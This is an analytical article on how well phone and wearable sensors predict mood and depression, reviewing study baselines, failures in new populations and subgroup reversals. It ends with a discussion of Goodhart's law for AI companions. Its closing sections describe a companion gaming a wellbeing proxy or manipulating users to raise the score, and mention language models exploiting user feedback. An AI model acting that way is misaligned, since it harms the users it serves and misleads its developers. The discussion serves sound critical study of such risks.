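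One neural network could adapt to a new patient by training on the first 80% of that patient's ratings and sensor data. This raised its R² to 0.293, but simply predicting the patient's mean rating from the same period gave an R² of 0.287 and a slightly smaller average error. A developer would therefore have to ask a new user for ratings to make any useful predictions, and after about 11 days of ratings, the mean was about as good as the network.

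Hammelrath and colleagues mention several limitations that suggest better data would give better results. The phones recorded a location only when they detected movement, and technical faults left gaps. The watch supplied summaries such as step counts instead of raw signals, and the models treated each two-hour window separately, without accounting for how the day had developed.

The team dropped 123 of the 403 patients who started because they answered too few surveys, and dropped others because they lacked usable location data. The patients who remained were more likely to be fit for work (81% against 72%), so the people with the worst data may well have been the most unwell.

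### Adults in St. Louis

The study by Zhu and colleagues addresses one of these weaknesses, because its neural network uses a sequence of up to 16 earlier surveys, or about three days of responses. The team kept the 133 participants who had answered enough surveys and tested the models on each person's last four, which covered roughly the final day of the study.

For negative affect, the full model raised R² from 40.2% with the person mean alone to 45.2%, and reduced the average error from 0.66 points to 0.62. By the calculation used for the Berlin study, the model explained 8.4% of the variance that the person mean left unexplained, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29. It would pick the worse of two moments about 59% of the time. For positive affect, the average error did not improve significantly, and R² fell from 36.1% to 32.5%.

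| Test | R² of the person mean | R² of the model | Share of remaining variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammelrath and colleagues, familiar patients, negative affect | 0.512 | 0.520 | 1.6% |
| Hammelrath and colleagues, new patients after adaptation, negative affect | 0.287 | 0.293 | 0.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, negative affect | 0.402 | 0.452 | 8.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, positive affect | 0.361 | 0.325 | None |

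The gain for negative affect is the best result in the table, but sensors do not account for all of it. The full model also used each participant's past mood reports, including their average and how much their ratings usually varied. A version without the average and variability, which relied on sensors, time and the participant's identity, had an R² of 36.6%, below that of the person mean. A different network that used only past moods had an R² of 35.5%. Neither model's average error differed significantly from that of the person mean.

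Sensor data and mood history may be informative only in combination. For example, a long evening at home might be a bad sign after two low days but neutral otherwise. Or the full model may simply have made better use of the mood history. Running the same network with the same mood history and no sensor data would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison does not include such a model.

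The 45.2% is probably a little too high as well. Zhu and colleagues tried 12 versions of the full model, combining six time windows with two ways of labelling locations, and reported the one with the smallest error on the test surveys. The best of 12 versions usually does well partly by luck. The test also covered only the day or so after training, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the model would still work weeks or months later.

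When participants were compared with themselves over time, each phone behaviour had only a tiny association with mood. All standardized coefficients were below 0.06, so no single behaviour could explain even half a percent of the changes in a person's mood. Participants felt slightly better after spending time in a wider variety of places and slightly worse after spending time at work. They also reported a little more negative affect when they had made or received more phone calls in the past hour. People may ring somebody because they are upset, or be upset by what they hear. A companion that treated fewer calls as a sign of improvement could discourage its users from phoning a friend on a bad day.

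The results are weak partly because the mood ratings are noisy. Zhu and colleagues estimated the reliability of changes in negative affect at 0.64, so about a third of the variation in those changes was noise. If the Berlin ratings were equally noisy, the best Berlin model explained about 2.6% of the predictable variation, compared with 1.6% of the total, which is still very little.

### Depressed people the model had never seen

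Asking every new user for two weeks of ratings is a nuisance, so a model that works without them would be valuable. Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*. They gave Apple Watches to people with moderate to severe depression and surveyed them five times a day during three eight-day periods. They trained the models on 195 people and tested them on 50 others, using only sensor data from the last 15 minutes to three hours and, in some versions, the previous night's sleep.

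The models did better than chance on 12 of the 15 questions, but only slightly. The highest AUC was 0.586, for whether people felt energetic at all. It was 0.573 for sadness, 0.554 for stress and 0.545 for anxiety. Happiness (0.508) and loneliness (0.516), two of the feelings a companion's developer would most want to detect, were among the three questions on which the models did no better than chance.

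Even these figures may overstate how well the models tracked changes in a person's mood. This AUC compares answers from across the whole test group, with each person contributing equally. With 50 people, at least 98% of the comparisons are between answers from different people. A model could therefore score above 0.5 by recognizing the kind of person who is often sad.

There is some sign that this happened. One of the most useful inputs in most of the models was Apple's estimate of the energy a body burns at rest. This differs between men and women, and Akre-Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have used it to infer a participant's sex. When the team kept only the "not at all" and "extremely" answers about sadness, the AUC rose to 0.710. That suggests that strong feelings are easier to detect, but dropping the middle answers also makes the comparison more likely to be between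 people who are rarely sad and people who are often very sad.

### The more favourable results

Some published figures are much better than these. Hart, Reis and colleagues (2022), in *Using Smartphone Sensor Paradata and Personalized Machine Learning Models*, reported a mean R² of about 0.31 for personal models of mood, fatigue, sleep quality and other states in 158 employees. The phones recorded how they were moved and tilted only while their owners filled in a questionnaire, which usually took about a minute. The models trained on the first 13 mornings of the study and predicted the answers for the last five.

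Hart and colleagues did not compare these models with each person's mean. Their R² also seems to be a different measure from the one in the Berlin and St. Louis studies. An R² that measures the share of variation explained is negative when a model predicts worse than the average, as happened with the new patients in Berlin. With so few mornings per person, this should have happened often here too, but the reported values run from 0 to 1. They are probably squared correlations, which cannot be negative.

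That matters a great deal when there are only five mornings to predict. If predictions have nothing to do with the answers, the expected squared correlation is

1 / (n − 1)

where n is the number of mornings. This is 0.25 for five mornings and 0.33 for four. Participants completed an average of 4.4 of the last five questionnaires, so models with no skill at all would be expected to score around 0.3, which is roughly what the team found. When they pooled everybody's data and removed the participants' identities, R² was about 0.01. By the half-point rule that MoodScope used, between 38% and 51% of the personal predictions were correct.

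*Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) found nine studies that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. Four reported encouraging accuracies of between 81% and 91%, and the higher figures came from personalized models or from combining several kinds of data.

Amin and colleagues quote this range without a baseline, which makes it very hard to interpret. If a patient is well on 85% of days, a model that predicts "well" every day is 85% accurate and misses every relapse. Some of the four models may do much better than that, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. The higher accuracy of personalized models is also weak evidence that they track changes, because learning each patient's usual state would raise accuracy too.

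Hammelrath and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which Jacobson and Chung predicted the hour-to-hour mood of undergraduates with symptoms of depression. Predicted and reported mood had an average correlation of about 0.59. The study did not test the person mean either. If the correlation was calculated separately for each student, the person mean could not have produced it, because a constant prediction does not correlate with anything. If it was calculated across students, much of it could come from differences in their average moods. Zhu and colleagues point out that the system was also not entirely passive, because students had to hold a finger against the phone's camera for 30 seconds every hour to measure their heart rate.

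### Learning from a weak estimate

A correlation of 0.13 is better than nothing, but even a companion that collects data every day would have trouble using such a weak estimate often enough to make up for its weakness.

Suppose a companion is trying to find out which of two kinds of message leaves a user in a better mood, and that the true difference is small, at 0.2 standard deviations of that user's mood. If it asked how the user felt after each message, it would need about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five messages a day this would take a little over five months. If it used a sensor estimate instead, and the estimate responded to messages in the same way as it responds to ordinary changes in mood, the number of messages would grow by a factor of

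1 / r²

where r is the correlation between estimated and reported changes. For a correlation of 0.13 the factor is about 60, and the companion would need more than 26 years. For the 0.29 from St. Louis, which relied partly on self-reports, it would need about five years.

A developer could shorten this by pooling data from thousands of users, but the companion would then mostly learn which messages work best on average rather than which work best for one person.

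Large language models do not remove this difficulty. A developer could give one a summary of a user's sleep, movement and heart rate and ask it to estimate their mood. The estimate would draw on general knowledge, such as that people are often irritable after a bad night. But the pooled models in Berlin had thousands of examples to learn such general patterns from, and they explained about 1% of the variation.

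A language model could estimate mood better by reading the user's messages. Someone who writes that they had a horrible day has more or less reported their mood, so an accurate estimate would depend very little on the wristband data. To show that the sensor data helped, a developer would have to run the model on the same messages with and without that data, and compare both sets of estimates with the person's mean mood.

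Sensors may be more useful over longer periods. A person's average mood is a good prediction of their mood the next day but a worse one months later, and DeMasi and colleagues noted that the average could drift over a long study. Someone who slides into depression over three months may gradually sleep at different hours and go out less, and a companion that still relied on their old average would miss the change. Two-week studies are too short to test whether sensors would detect it, and very few studies have followed diagnosed patients for much longer. Amin and colleagues say the field still lacks studies lasting a year or more and markers confirmed in individual patients.

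For shorter periods, Zhu and colleagues recommend using phone data to supplement people's own reports, perhaps so that an app can ask less often. Their participants answered about 69% of the surveys even though they were paid, so there is a limit to how much anyone can ask. A companion can ask more easily than a survey app because asking how someone's day went is a normal part of conversation.

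## Tests in new samples and across social groups

Most of the studies above tested a model on people recruited in the same way, and usually in the same place and months, as the people it was trained on. A companion sold in an app store might apply a mood model built on volunteers in St. Louis to night-shift nurses, pensioners and students on another continent. Several teams have tested depression models under changes like these, and accuracy usually fell most of the way to chance. In some groups, behaviours that the models linked to better health were associated with more depression. This is a bigger problem for a companion that optimizes for those behaviours than for a researcher studying them.

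### The same procedure in two samples

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, ran the same analysis on 57 students at a large American university and on 5,262 people from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. All of them used MindDoc, an Android app in which users answer questions about mood and symptoms up to three times a day and receive a depression assessment after two weeks. The researchers computed 170 features from two weeks of location data and trained models to distinguish people with at least mild depression from people without it.

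Location data gave an AUC of 0.82 among the students but only 0.57 across the country. A national model that used only demographic data such as age and gender reached 0.59, and adding location and step counts raised it to 0.60. A developer who already had the demographic data from a sign-up form would have gained almost nothing by also tracking location and steps.

The researchers trained a new model on the national sample rather than reusing the student model. The national sample had about 90 times as many people, but the new model still performed poorly, so learning patterns specific to one campus can't be the only reason for poor performance. Location seems to contain less information about depression when the people are more varied.

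Luck may explain part of the gap. If about half of the 57 students were depressed, the 95% interval for their AUC is roughly 0.71 to 0.93 by a standard formula, and even the bottom of that range is well above 0.57. Adding step counts and demographics to the student model lowered its AUC to 0.72, which suggests that it had too many features for so few people. The students also took part in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed most American campuses, so their movements may have been unusual.

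Müller and colleagues suggest that students' movements are more informative because a university gives everybody similar places to go and similar reasons to go there. A student who stays in all day is probably missing something, but other people have many more reasons to be at home.

Splitting the mixed population into separate social groups did not improve prediction on average. The team trained separate models for groups defined by gender, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation or urban and rural residence, and for combinations of two of these traits, such as women aged 16 to 25. The AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52, slightly worse than the single national model. Some of the groups were small, but models for the larger ones did no better. Grouping people by how they moved, or keeping only those with the most location data, didn't help either.

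### Eighteen methods and four years of students

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a team at the University of Washington, directly tested whether methods for detecting depressive symptoms transfer from one sample to another. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, they used phones and Fitbits to follow undergraduates at one American university for ten weeks every spring from 2018 to 2021, collecting 705 person-years of data from 497 people. They then compared 18 methods for detecting at least mild symptoms: nine published ones, eight deep-learning approaches designed mostly to help models cope with new settings, and their own method, Reorder.

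Reorder cuts four weeks of behaviour into ten pieces, shuffles them and trains a neural network to restore their order and predict depression at the same time. The idea is that the way behaviour changes from day to day differs less between people than raw step counts do.

The scores below are balanced accuracies. A method's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on reports that indicate depression and its accuracy on reports that don't. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

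| Method | Later weeks, same people | A year left out of training | People who returned in another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about behaviour at certain times of day | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
| Changes in the trend of each behaviour | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.545 |
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
| Average location and screen use | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.565 |

The method that did best within a year did no better than guessing when tested on a new year. Reorder scored highest on a new year, at 0.547, which is equivalent to catching 55% of the depressed reports while wrongly flagging 45% of the rest. Daily steps fell by nearly half during the pandemic, and predicting across it was even harder. When the team trained on the years before the lockdown and tested on the years after it, or the reverse, no method averaged more than 0.528.

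*GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, used four datasets collected at two universities in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. When models were trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the best published method had an AUC of 0.541 and Reorder had 0.575. The best AUC was 0.531 when models were trained on data from one university and tested on data from the other.

For the 81 students who took part in both years, training on one year and testing on the other raised Reorder's AUC to 0.616. The researchers conclude that differences between people hurt performance more than differences between years. That may be right, but the sample is small, and someone who is depressed one spring is more likely than average to be depressed the next, so a model could raise its AUC a lot by recognizing the person.

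Despite these failures, shorter sleep and more frequent phone unlocking at night went with higher depression scores in every year of the four-year data, with correlations only a little above 0.1. The models probably failed because the scale of each behaviour and its relation to the others changed from year to year, and a model with dozens of features has to get both right.

Two newer papers, *OAK-Mind* (2026) and *PULSE* (2026), use language models to interpret sensor data but still treat generalization as an open challenge. *PULSE* recommends separate evaluations for new populations, for people within one population and for personalized models, instead of a single accuracy figure.

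### Recognizing the person instead of the illness

The first column of the GLOBEM table shows why a single figure is misleading. Its models were trained on the first 80% of each student's data, including earlier answers about depression, and tested on the rest. This is a fair test for an app that collects questionnaires from its users before making predictions, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would work for someone who has just installed the app.

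Many researchers have unintentionally blurred this distinction. A dataset usually contains many records per person, each covering a few seconds, a day or a week. If a team shuffles all the records and sets some aside for testing, nearly everyone has records in both the training data and the test data.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to show how a model can score well by recognising individuals rather than detecting disease. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on a person it has never seen will be right about half the time. But if the model trains on nine of each person's ten records, it learns that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is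 healthy, and scores 100% on the remaining records.

The team showed the same effect in real data from 30 people who carried a phone during activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. When they split the data by record, a model identifying the activity was wrong about 2% of the time, even with only two people in the data. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30.

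They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes. The 28 studies that split their data by record had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in those that split by person. This comparison is rough because the two sets of studies involved different tasks, but it is consistent with the experiment.

Phone data make this shortcut easy because people's routines are distinctive. Xu and colleagues found that a simple model with ten data points per student could pick the right student out of 534 about 87% of the time. Accuracy was this high partly because each data point covered four weeks and neighbouring points shared many of the same days. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* similarly notes that all the questionnaires from one user of a health app form a hidden group, which developers have to know about before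 they can design a proper test.

Splitting by person is not always right either, because a companion that has known its user for months can legitimately use that user's past data. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* makes this objection, and adds that splitting by record could make a small study appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. Randomly splitting one user's records would also let the model learn from next week's mood when it predicts today's, as happened in the personal models of Pratap and colleagues.

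### Recognizing the clinic

A model can likewise infer who is depressed from where people were recruited. In *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues combined two weeks of Garmin watch data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 outpatients at a clinic in Trier, Germany. Their model separated people above and below the usual depression cut-off with an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 79%.

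However, 82 of the 95 outpatients were above the cut-off, compared with 47 of the 187 students. A rule that called every outpatient depressed and every student healthy would also have been right 79% of the time. When the researchers used only the site to predict depression, the AUC was 0.78. Adding the watch data raised it to 0.85.

The watch data therefore added something, but it is hard to say how much of the 0.82 came from depression. The outpatients were about six years older on average, even after the team selected students to match them in age, and people with jobs or families may keep different hours from students. When the team adjusted for bedtime, two of the three strongest predictors dropped out of the top three. The student study also screened out people with moderate to severe depression, so nearly all of the most severe cases were outpatients.

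The clearest test would be to train the model on the students and apply it to the outpatients. Hehlmann and colleagues could not do this because depression was too unevenly distributed between the sites. Only 13 outpatients were below the cut-off, too few to show whether the watch data could distinguish depressed patients from the others.

Pooling studies can still help if researchers do it carefully. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, combined CrossCheck, a study of 61 people with schizophrenia and related disorders, with StudentLife, a study of 48 Dartmouth students. They predicted ratings of stress and sleep quality, the only two outcomes that both studies measured similarly. For each participant, they compared a model trained on that person's study with a model trained on both studies, leaving the participant's own data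 out of both models.

The combined models were more likely to beat a baseline that always predicts the average rating in the training data. Combining data tended to help when it made the training set more similar to the person being predicted. This is encouraging, since patients and students live very different lives. But the combined models were still trained on other people from the participant's own study, so the result does not show that a model would work in a new study. The comparison also did not use each person's own average rating, which is a much harder baseline to beat.

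### When more movement goes with more depression

*Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* offers an explanation for the AUC of 0.55 in the national sample mentioned earlier. The researchers had 16 weeks of phone data from 650 Americans, collected between 2019 and 2021. They trained one model on the whole sample, then checked how each behaviour related to depression within particular groups. Several associations changed direction. The table shows how the odds of clinically significant depression differed with each standard deviation increase in a behaviour.

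| Behaviour | Less depression with more of it | More depression with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular daily movement | Employed people: odds 15% lower | People on disability: odds 55% higher |
| Time spread evenly over places | Family income of $60,000 to $99,999: 29% lower | Family income under $20,000: 42% higher |
| Time in transit | Insured people: 14% lower | Uninsured people: 38% higher |
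| Phone use in the morning | Ages 18 to 25: 54% lower | Ages 65 to 74: 82% higher |

The model had learned the majority's pattern, in which more movement generally meant a lower predicted risk, and applied it to everyone. Its AUC was 0.46 among people with family incomes under $20,000 and 0.45 among the uninsured, so it ranked people in these groups slightly worse than chance.

The model did even worse when comparing people from different groups. It gave depressed people with jobs a lower risk than healthy people without jobs in 57% of comparisons. It rated healthy unemployed people as higher risk than depressed people from other groups in 62% of comparisons. A service that offered help to those with the highest scores would have passed over many depressed employees in favour of healthy unemployed people.

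Some of the reversals may be due to chance. The sample included only 43 uninsured people and 22 people aged 65 to 74, and the interval for the uninsured runs from 12% to 68% higher odds. The team looked at many behaviours in many groups, so a few associations will have reversed by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the three reversals involving movement, because they were all in groups with little money or poor health. But these groups overlap, so the three reversals shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

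A wrong direction is much more serious for an optimization target than a wrong size. Suppose a model assumes that wellbeing rises by b for each unit of extra movement, while the true effect for some user is β. If a companion persuades the user to move more by an amount Δ, then

predicted change = bΔ, actual change = βΔ

If b is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the user gets a quarter of the predicted benefit, which is disappointing but harmless. If β is −0.2 instead, the user gets worse every time the companion succeeds, and a more persuasive companion does more harm. The predicted score rises by the same amount in both cases, so a companion that learns only from the score could not detect the mistake.

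Average results could hide it too. If β is 0.2 for 90% of users and −0.4 for the other 10%, the average effect is

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14

A developer who ran a proper trial but looked only at the average would see a benefit and miss the harm to one user in ten. Training on feedback can teach a model to treat a minority of users differently, but only if the feedback shows that they differ from the rest.

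However, the odds in the table don't estimate β. They compare people who move more with people who move less, and don't show what would happen if anyone changed how much they moved. The researchers suggest that people on low incomes or disability may travel to deal with the stressful bureaucracy around government payments. Many low-paid essential workers also had to keep commuting during the pandemic despite the risk of infection. Hardship could then cause both the travel and the depression, and walking for leisure might still help these people.

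The same caution applies to the groups in which movement looks healthy, since employed people may keep regular hours because they are well enough to work. The location features are also too crude for a companion to distinguish which kind of trip it has encouraged, because an hour on the bus counts as time in transit whether the person is going to a benefits office or the beach.

### The people and phones that are missing

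Reversals like these are easy to miss when the data don't include the people who would reveal them. StudentLife and both GLOBEM projects recruited only students. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of research on undergraduates, rated the certainty of the evidence very low in every study and judged that most of the datasets did not adequately represent even college students.

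The national samples are broader but still skewed. About 69% of the MindDoc users were women and 60% were aged 18 to 25. The users had also chosen to install a mood-tracking app. In the sample of 650, 74% were women and 82% were white.

Studies also exclude people after recruitment. Müller and colleagues had 9,562 volunteers in the United States and dropped 3,460 of them (36%) because their phones had recorded too few locations. For the same reason, they dropped 39% of the students who completed the survey. The study of 650 people kept only those who had filled in a depression questionnaire in all six reporting periods. Hehlmann and colleagues required usable watch data on at least seven of 14 days, which excluded many participants, particularly patients.

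As in the Berlin study, the people with the worst data may have been the most unwell. A companion's developer could not exclude them as easily as researchers can, because they would still be using the product.

Gaps in the data can help with prediction. In the student sample, depressed people had fewer location records. MindDoc logged a location only when a person moved, so fewer records partly reflect staying put, but missing data would produce the same pattern. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a systematic review, includes a study of people with schizophrenia in which accelerometer coverage and the timing of survey answers were associated with later symptom scores. For a similar reason, Adler and colleagues gave their models the number of missing days as an input.

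Using missing data to predict low mood is sensible for monitoring but unsuitable for an optimization target. If missing data lower the predicted mood, a companion could raise its score just by reminding people to charge their phones. An operating system update that restricted background location could also make thousands of people appear to fall ill on the same day.

Differences between phones create similar problems. The two national studies included only Android users, so their results may not hold for iPhones. One of the nine published methods in GLOBEM originally had separate models for Android and iOS. One of the GLOBEM universities took steps and sleep from a Fitbit, while the other inferred activity and sleep from phone sensors. CrossCheck participants all had the same Samsung model, but the Dartmouth students used various Android phones, either their own or a Nexus that the researchers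 provided. To combine those two studies, Adler and colleagues had to leave out Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, ambient sound, light and charging data, because one study lacked them or recorded them in a form that did not match the other's.

Income affects which phone people can afford and how long they keep it. A model may therefore treat differences in phone quality as differences in behaviour between groups, and a new phone could suddenly change someone's predicted mood.

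### Whether local and personal models solve the problem

A developer could reasonably reply that one model need not work for everyone. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funded the study of 650 people, describes two alternatives in *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups* that the study's researchers favour or consider possible: models for smaller, targeted populations, and models built from one person's data over time.

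The results so far are mixed. Müller's separate models for demographic groups failed, perhaps because a category such as "women aged 16 to 25" still includes people with very different lives. In the study of 650 people, a personalized model raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68. But using each participant's PHQ-8 score from the day of installation as the prediction for the rest of the study gave an AUC above 0.80. That score identified who was depressed better than the sensing did, though it could not show whether anyone was getting better or worse. When Adler and colleagues personalized their models by matching the training data to each participant, only the predictions of stress in CrossCheck improved.

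A model fitted to one group also needs questionnaire answers from that group. With correlations around 0.1, a developer would need about 780 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the association, let alone noticing that it ran in an unexpected direction. Twenty groups would require more than 15,000 people. A large company could recruit that many, but the developers of a small companion app probably couldn't.

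The most favourable evidence for local models comes from students in six countries. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) uses mood reports that 167 students in China, Denmark, India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom gave about every half hour for four weeks. In federated learning, each country keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, which averages them. The paper's system, FedFAP, has a shared network for the features recorded in all six countries and a local network in each country for the rest.

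FedFAP classified moods as positive, neutral or negative with an average AUC of 0.744. It reached about 0.78 to 0.88 in India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom, where ordinary models trained on pooled data mostly scored below 0.55. It reached about 0.65 in Denmark but only about 0.52 in China, where two of the pooled models scored 0.61 to 0.62. The researchers attribute the Chinese result to missing data, because they had to discard 17 features that were missing more than 80% of their values.

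These are large gains, and the researchers tested the models on new students from the same countries as the training data. Nobody tested FedFAP on a seventh country, where it would have had no local network. The pooled models could also use only the shared features, so FedFAP may have done better because it had more information. A pooled model that could handle missing features might have done as well.

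The samples were also tiny. Denmark had 17 students, so each round of testing there involved three or four people. The team tried several network designs, averaging methods and lengths of training, and the headline figure is the best result. With the final design, AUCs ranged from 0.567 after the shortest training to 0.744 after the longest. The team didn't check the chosen version on a further set of students, so 0.744 is probably too high.

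In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach and try to make a single model general enough to work on new samples. A language model first turns several days of sensor data into a written description, including how stable someone's routine is and whether they have become less active. It then predicts anxiety and depression scores from the description alone. The researchers train the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate predictions without specifying what a good description looks like, so it gradually learns to write down whatever helps it predict.

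On datasets left out of training, the system's average error for depression was 3.2% to 9.6% lower than that of the strongest conventional models, which included Reorder, and 27.4% to 57.6% lower than that of other approaches using language models. A system trained on one collection of datasets also worked about as well, without retraining, on another collection with different sensors and processing. The second result is more impressive because earlier models could not transfer in this way.

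The gain in accuracy is modest, though. If a conventional model were wrong by 1.5 points on average, TimeSRL would be wrong by about 1.36 to 1.45. The conventional models were also weak baselines, since Reorder had barely beaten guessing on a new year of students. Beating them doesn't show that the predictions are good enough to steer a companion.

Written descriptions may well handle differences in scale, since "walks much less than usual" can apply both to someone who normally takes 3,000 steps a day and to someone who takes 12,000. But they don't automatically handle associations that reverse between groups. "Goes out at regular times" could describe a contented office worker or a person on disability who has to attend a string of appointments. The model would need examples of both, and the description would need to include something that distinguishes them.

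## Why a signal that predicts wellbeing may fail to raise it

Even if a developer solved every problem described so far and had a signal that predicted wellbeing equally well for office workers, pensioners and people on disability, a companion that raised the signal might do nothing for its users, or harm them. The signal's accuracy was established on people whom nobody was trying to influence, but the companion is meant to influence its users. Economists, medical statisticians and AI researchers have each worked out what can go wrong, mostly without reference to one another. Their theories all imply that a good predictor can be a bad target, depending on what the companion can do to change it.

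### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general warning is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now usually say, more bluntly, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer can't tell from either version which signals will collapse, or how badly.

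*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes what someone wants (the goal) from what they can measure (the metric). A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the metric destroys its statistical relationship to the goal, and the paper describes four mechanisms that can cause this. For a companion, the goal is lasting wellbeing and the metric is the wellbeing signal.

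Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus random error, because the cases that score highest also tend to have large errors in their favor. A companion that looks for the nights when its user's wristband recorded the most sleep will find some nights of good sleep and some when the wristband mistook lying still during a film for sleep. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

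Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization pushes a signal outside the range in which anyone observed it. Take an invented curve on which a person's wellbeing, from 1 to 7, peaks at eight hours of sleep:

wellbeing = 5 − 0.25 × (hours − 8)²

Someone who sleeps six hours scores 4, and someone who sleeps eight scores 5. A developer whose volunteers all slept between six and eight hours might fit a straight line that rises by half a point per hour, and it would match their scores well. For eleven hours of sleep, the line predicts 6.5, while the curve gives 2.75. The developer's model is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe changes of regime, where the relationship differs beyond some point. For example, once a user has had enough sleep, any further "sleep" the wristband records may be time spent lying awake in bed. Measuring ordinary nights more carefully could reveal the curve,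 but it would not show what happens after a change of regime.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a signal breaks the link that made it informative. Perhaps people travel further because a good mood gets them out of the house. If so, a companion that persuades someone to go out will increase the distance they travel without improving their mood, because mood affects going out but not the reverse. The companion could also raise the recorded distance without any extra travel, by persuading the user to carry a phone they used to leave at home.

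Or the companion could act on a shared cause. If a regular job makes people travel more and also feel better, helping an unemployed user find one raises both distance travelled and wellbeing. But once all the users have jobs, the remaining differences in distance have less to do with wellbeing, so there is less reason to keep increasing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar problem with chatbot answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict quality may learn to favour length, and optimizing answers for its predictions then makes them longer but no better.

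Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose aims differ from the designer's manipulates the signal. Suppose a companion alerts a user's sister when slow speech and long pauses suggest the user is depressed. Users who don't want to worry their sisters will learn to talk faster, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. The companion can also manipulate the signal, because its developer wants users to be well but rewards it for the score. It might discover that asking quick-fire questions makes people speak faster, which raises the score. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. In later training experiments, language models have exploited user feedback.

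### How much noise costs

The cost of noise alone is easy to calculate. If signal and wellbeing are both normally distributed and we measure each in standard deviations (SD) from its average, then

expected wellbeing = r × signal

where r is the correlation between them. Distance travelled correlates with depressive symptoms at −0.25 across people, so take r = 0.25 for distance and wellbeing. Cases that are 2 SD above average on the signal, which is unusually high, are on average only 0.5 SD above average on wellbeing. Individual cases vary widely around that figure, and about 30% of them have below-average wellbeing.

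This is disappointing but not harmful, and stronger selection still raises expected wellbeing. The highest signal out of 100 random cases will be about 2.5 SD above average, with expected wellbeing 0.63 SD above average. For the highest out of 10,000, those figures rise to about 3.9 SD and 0.96 SD.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes regressional Goodhart as probably the easiest of the four kinds to deal with, because Bayesian statistics corrects for it. In this example, the correction is to multiply every signal by 0.25. If all the signals are equally noisy, this doesn't change which case ranks highest. It matters a lot when a companion compares a message it has sent five times with one it has sent five hundred times, because the rarer message's apparent success is much more likely to be luck.

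The calculation depends on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. When extreme errors are common enough, particularly when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top values of the metric. GPS can produce errors of roughly this type. A single false reading 300 km away adds 600 km to the day's distance, so a person's most mobile days on record may be mainly GPS errors and flights. If a companion treated those days as its greatest successes, it would be learning from measurement errors.

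The discussion so far concerns selection, which means picking out cases that arose on their own, as when a health service looks for people who travel very little. A companion that gets people to travel more is intervening, so the 0.5 SD figure no longer applies. Raising someone's distance travelled by 2 SD could raise their wellbeing by more than 0.5 SD, leave it unchanged, or lower it.

### What the companion's actions do

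Which of these happens depends on how the companion's available actions affect both the signal and wellbeing. Their correlation in the population isn't enough to predict the outcome. An invented example with two actions shows why.

Action A is to suggest a walk with a friend. Each unit of effort that the companion puts into A raises distance travelled by 1 and wellbeing by 0.2, in arbitrary units. Action B is to suggest an errand on the far side of town. Each unit of B raises distance by 2 and lowers wellbeing by 0.1, since the trip is long and dull. If a and b are the efforts, then

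change in distance = a + 2b

change in wellbeing = 0.2a − 0.1b

Users will tolerate only a limited number of suggestions, so the efforts must satisfy a² + b² = 1. The companion raises distance most by dividing its effort in proportion to what each action adds to distance, in the ratio 1 to 2.

| Policy | Effort on walks | Effort on errands | Change in distance | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
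| Maximize distance | 0.45 | 0.89 | +2.24 | 0 |
| Suggest only walks | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.20 |
| Suggest only errands | 0 | 1 | +2 | −0.10 |
| Maximize distance when errands lower wellbeing by 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 | +2.24 | −0.02 |

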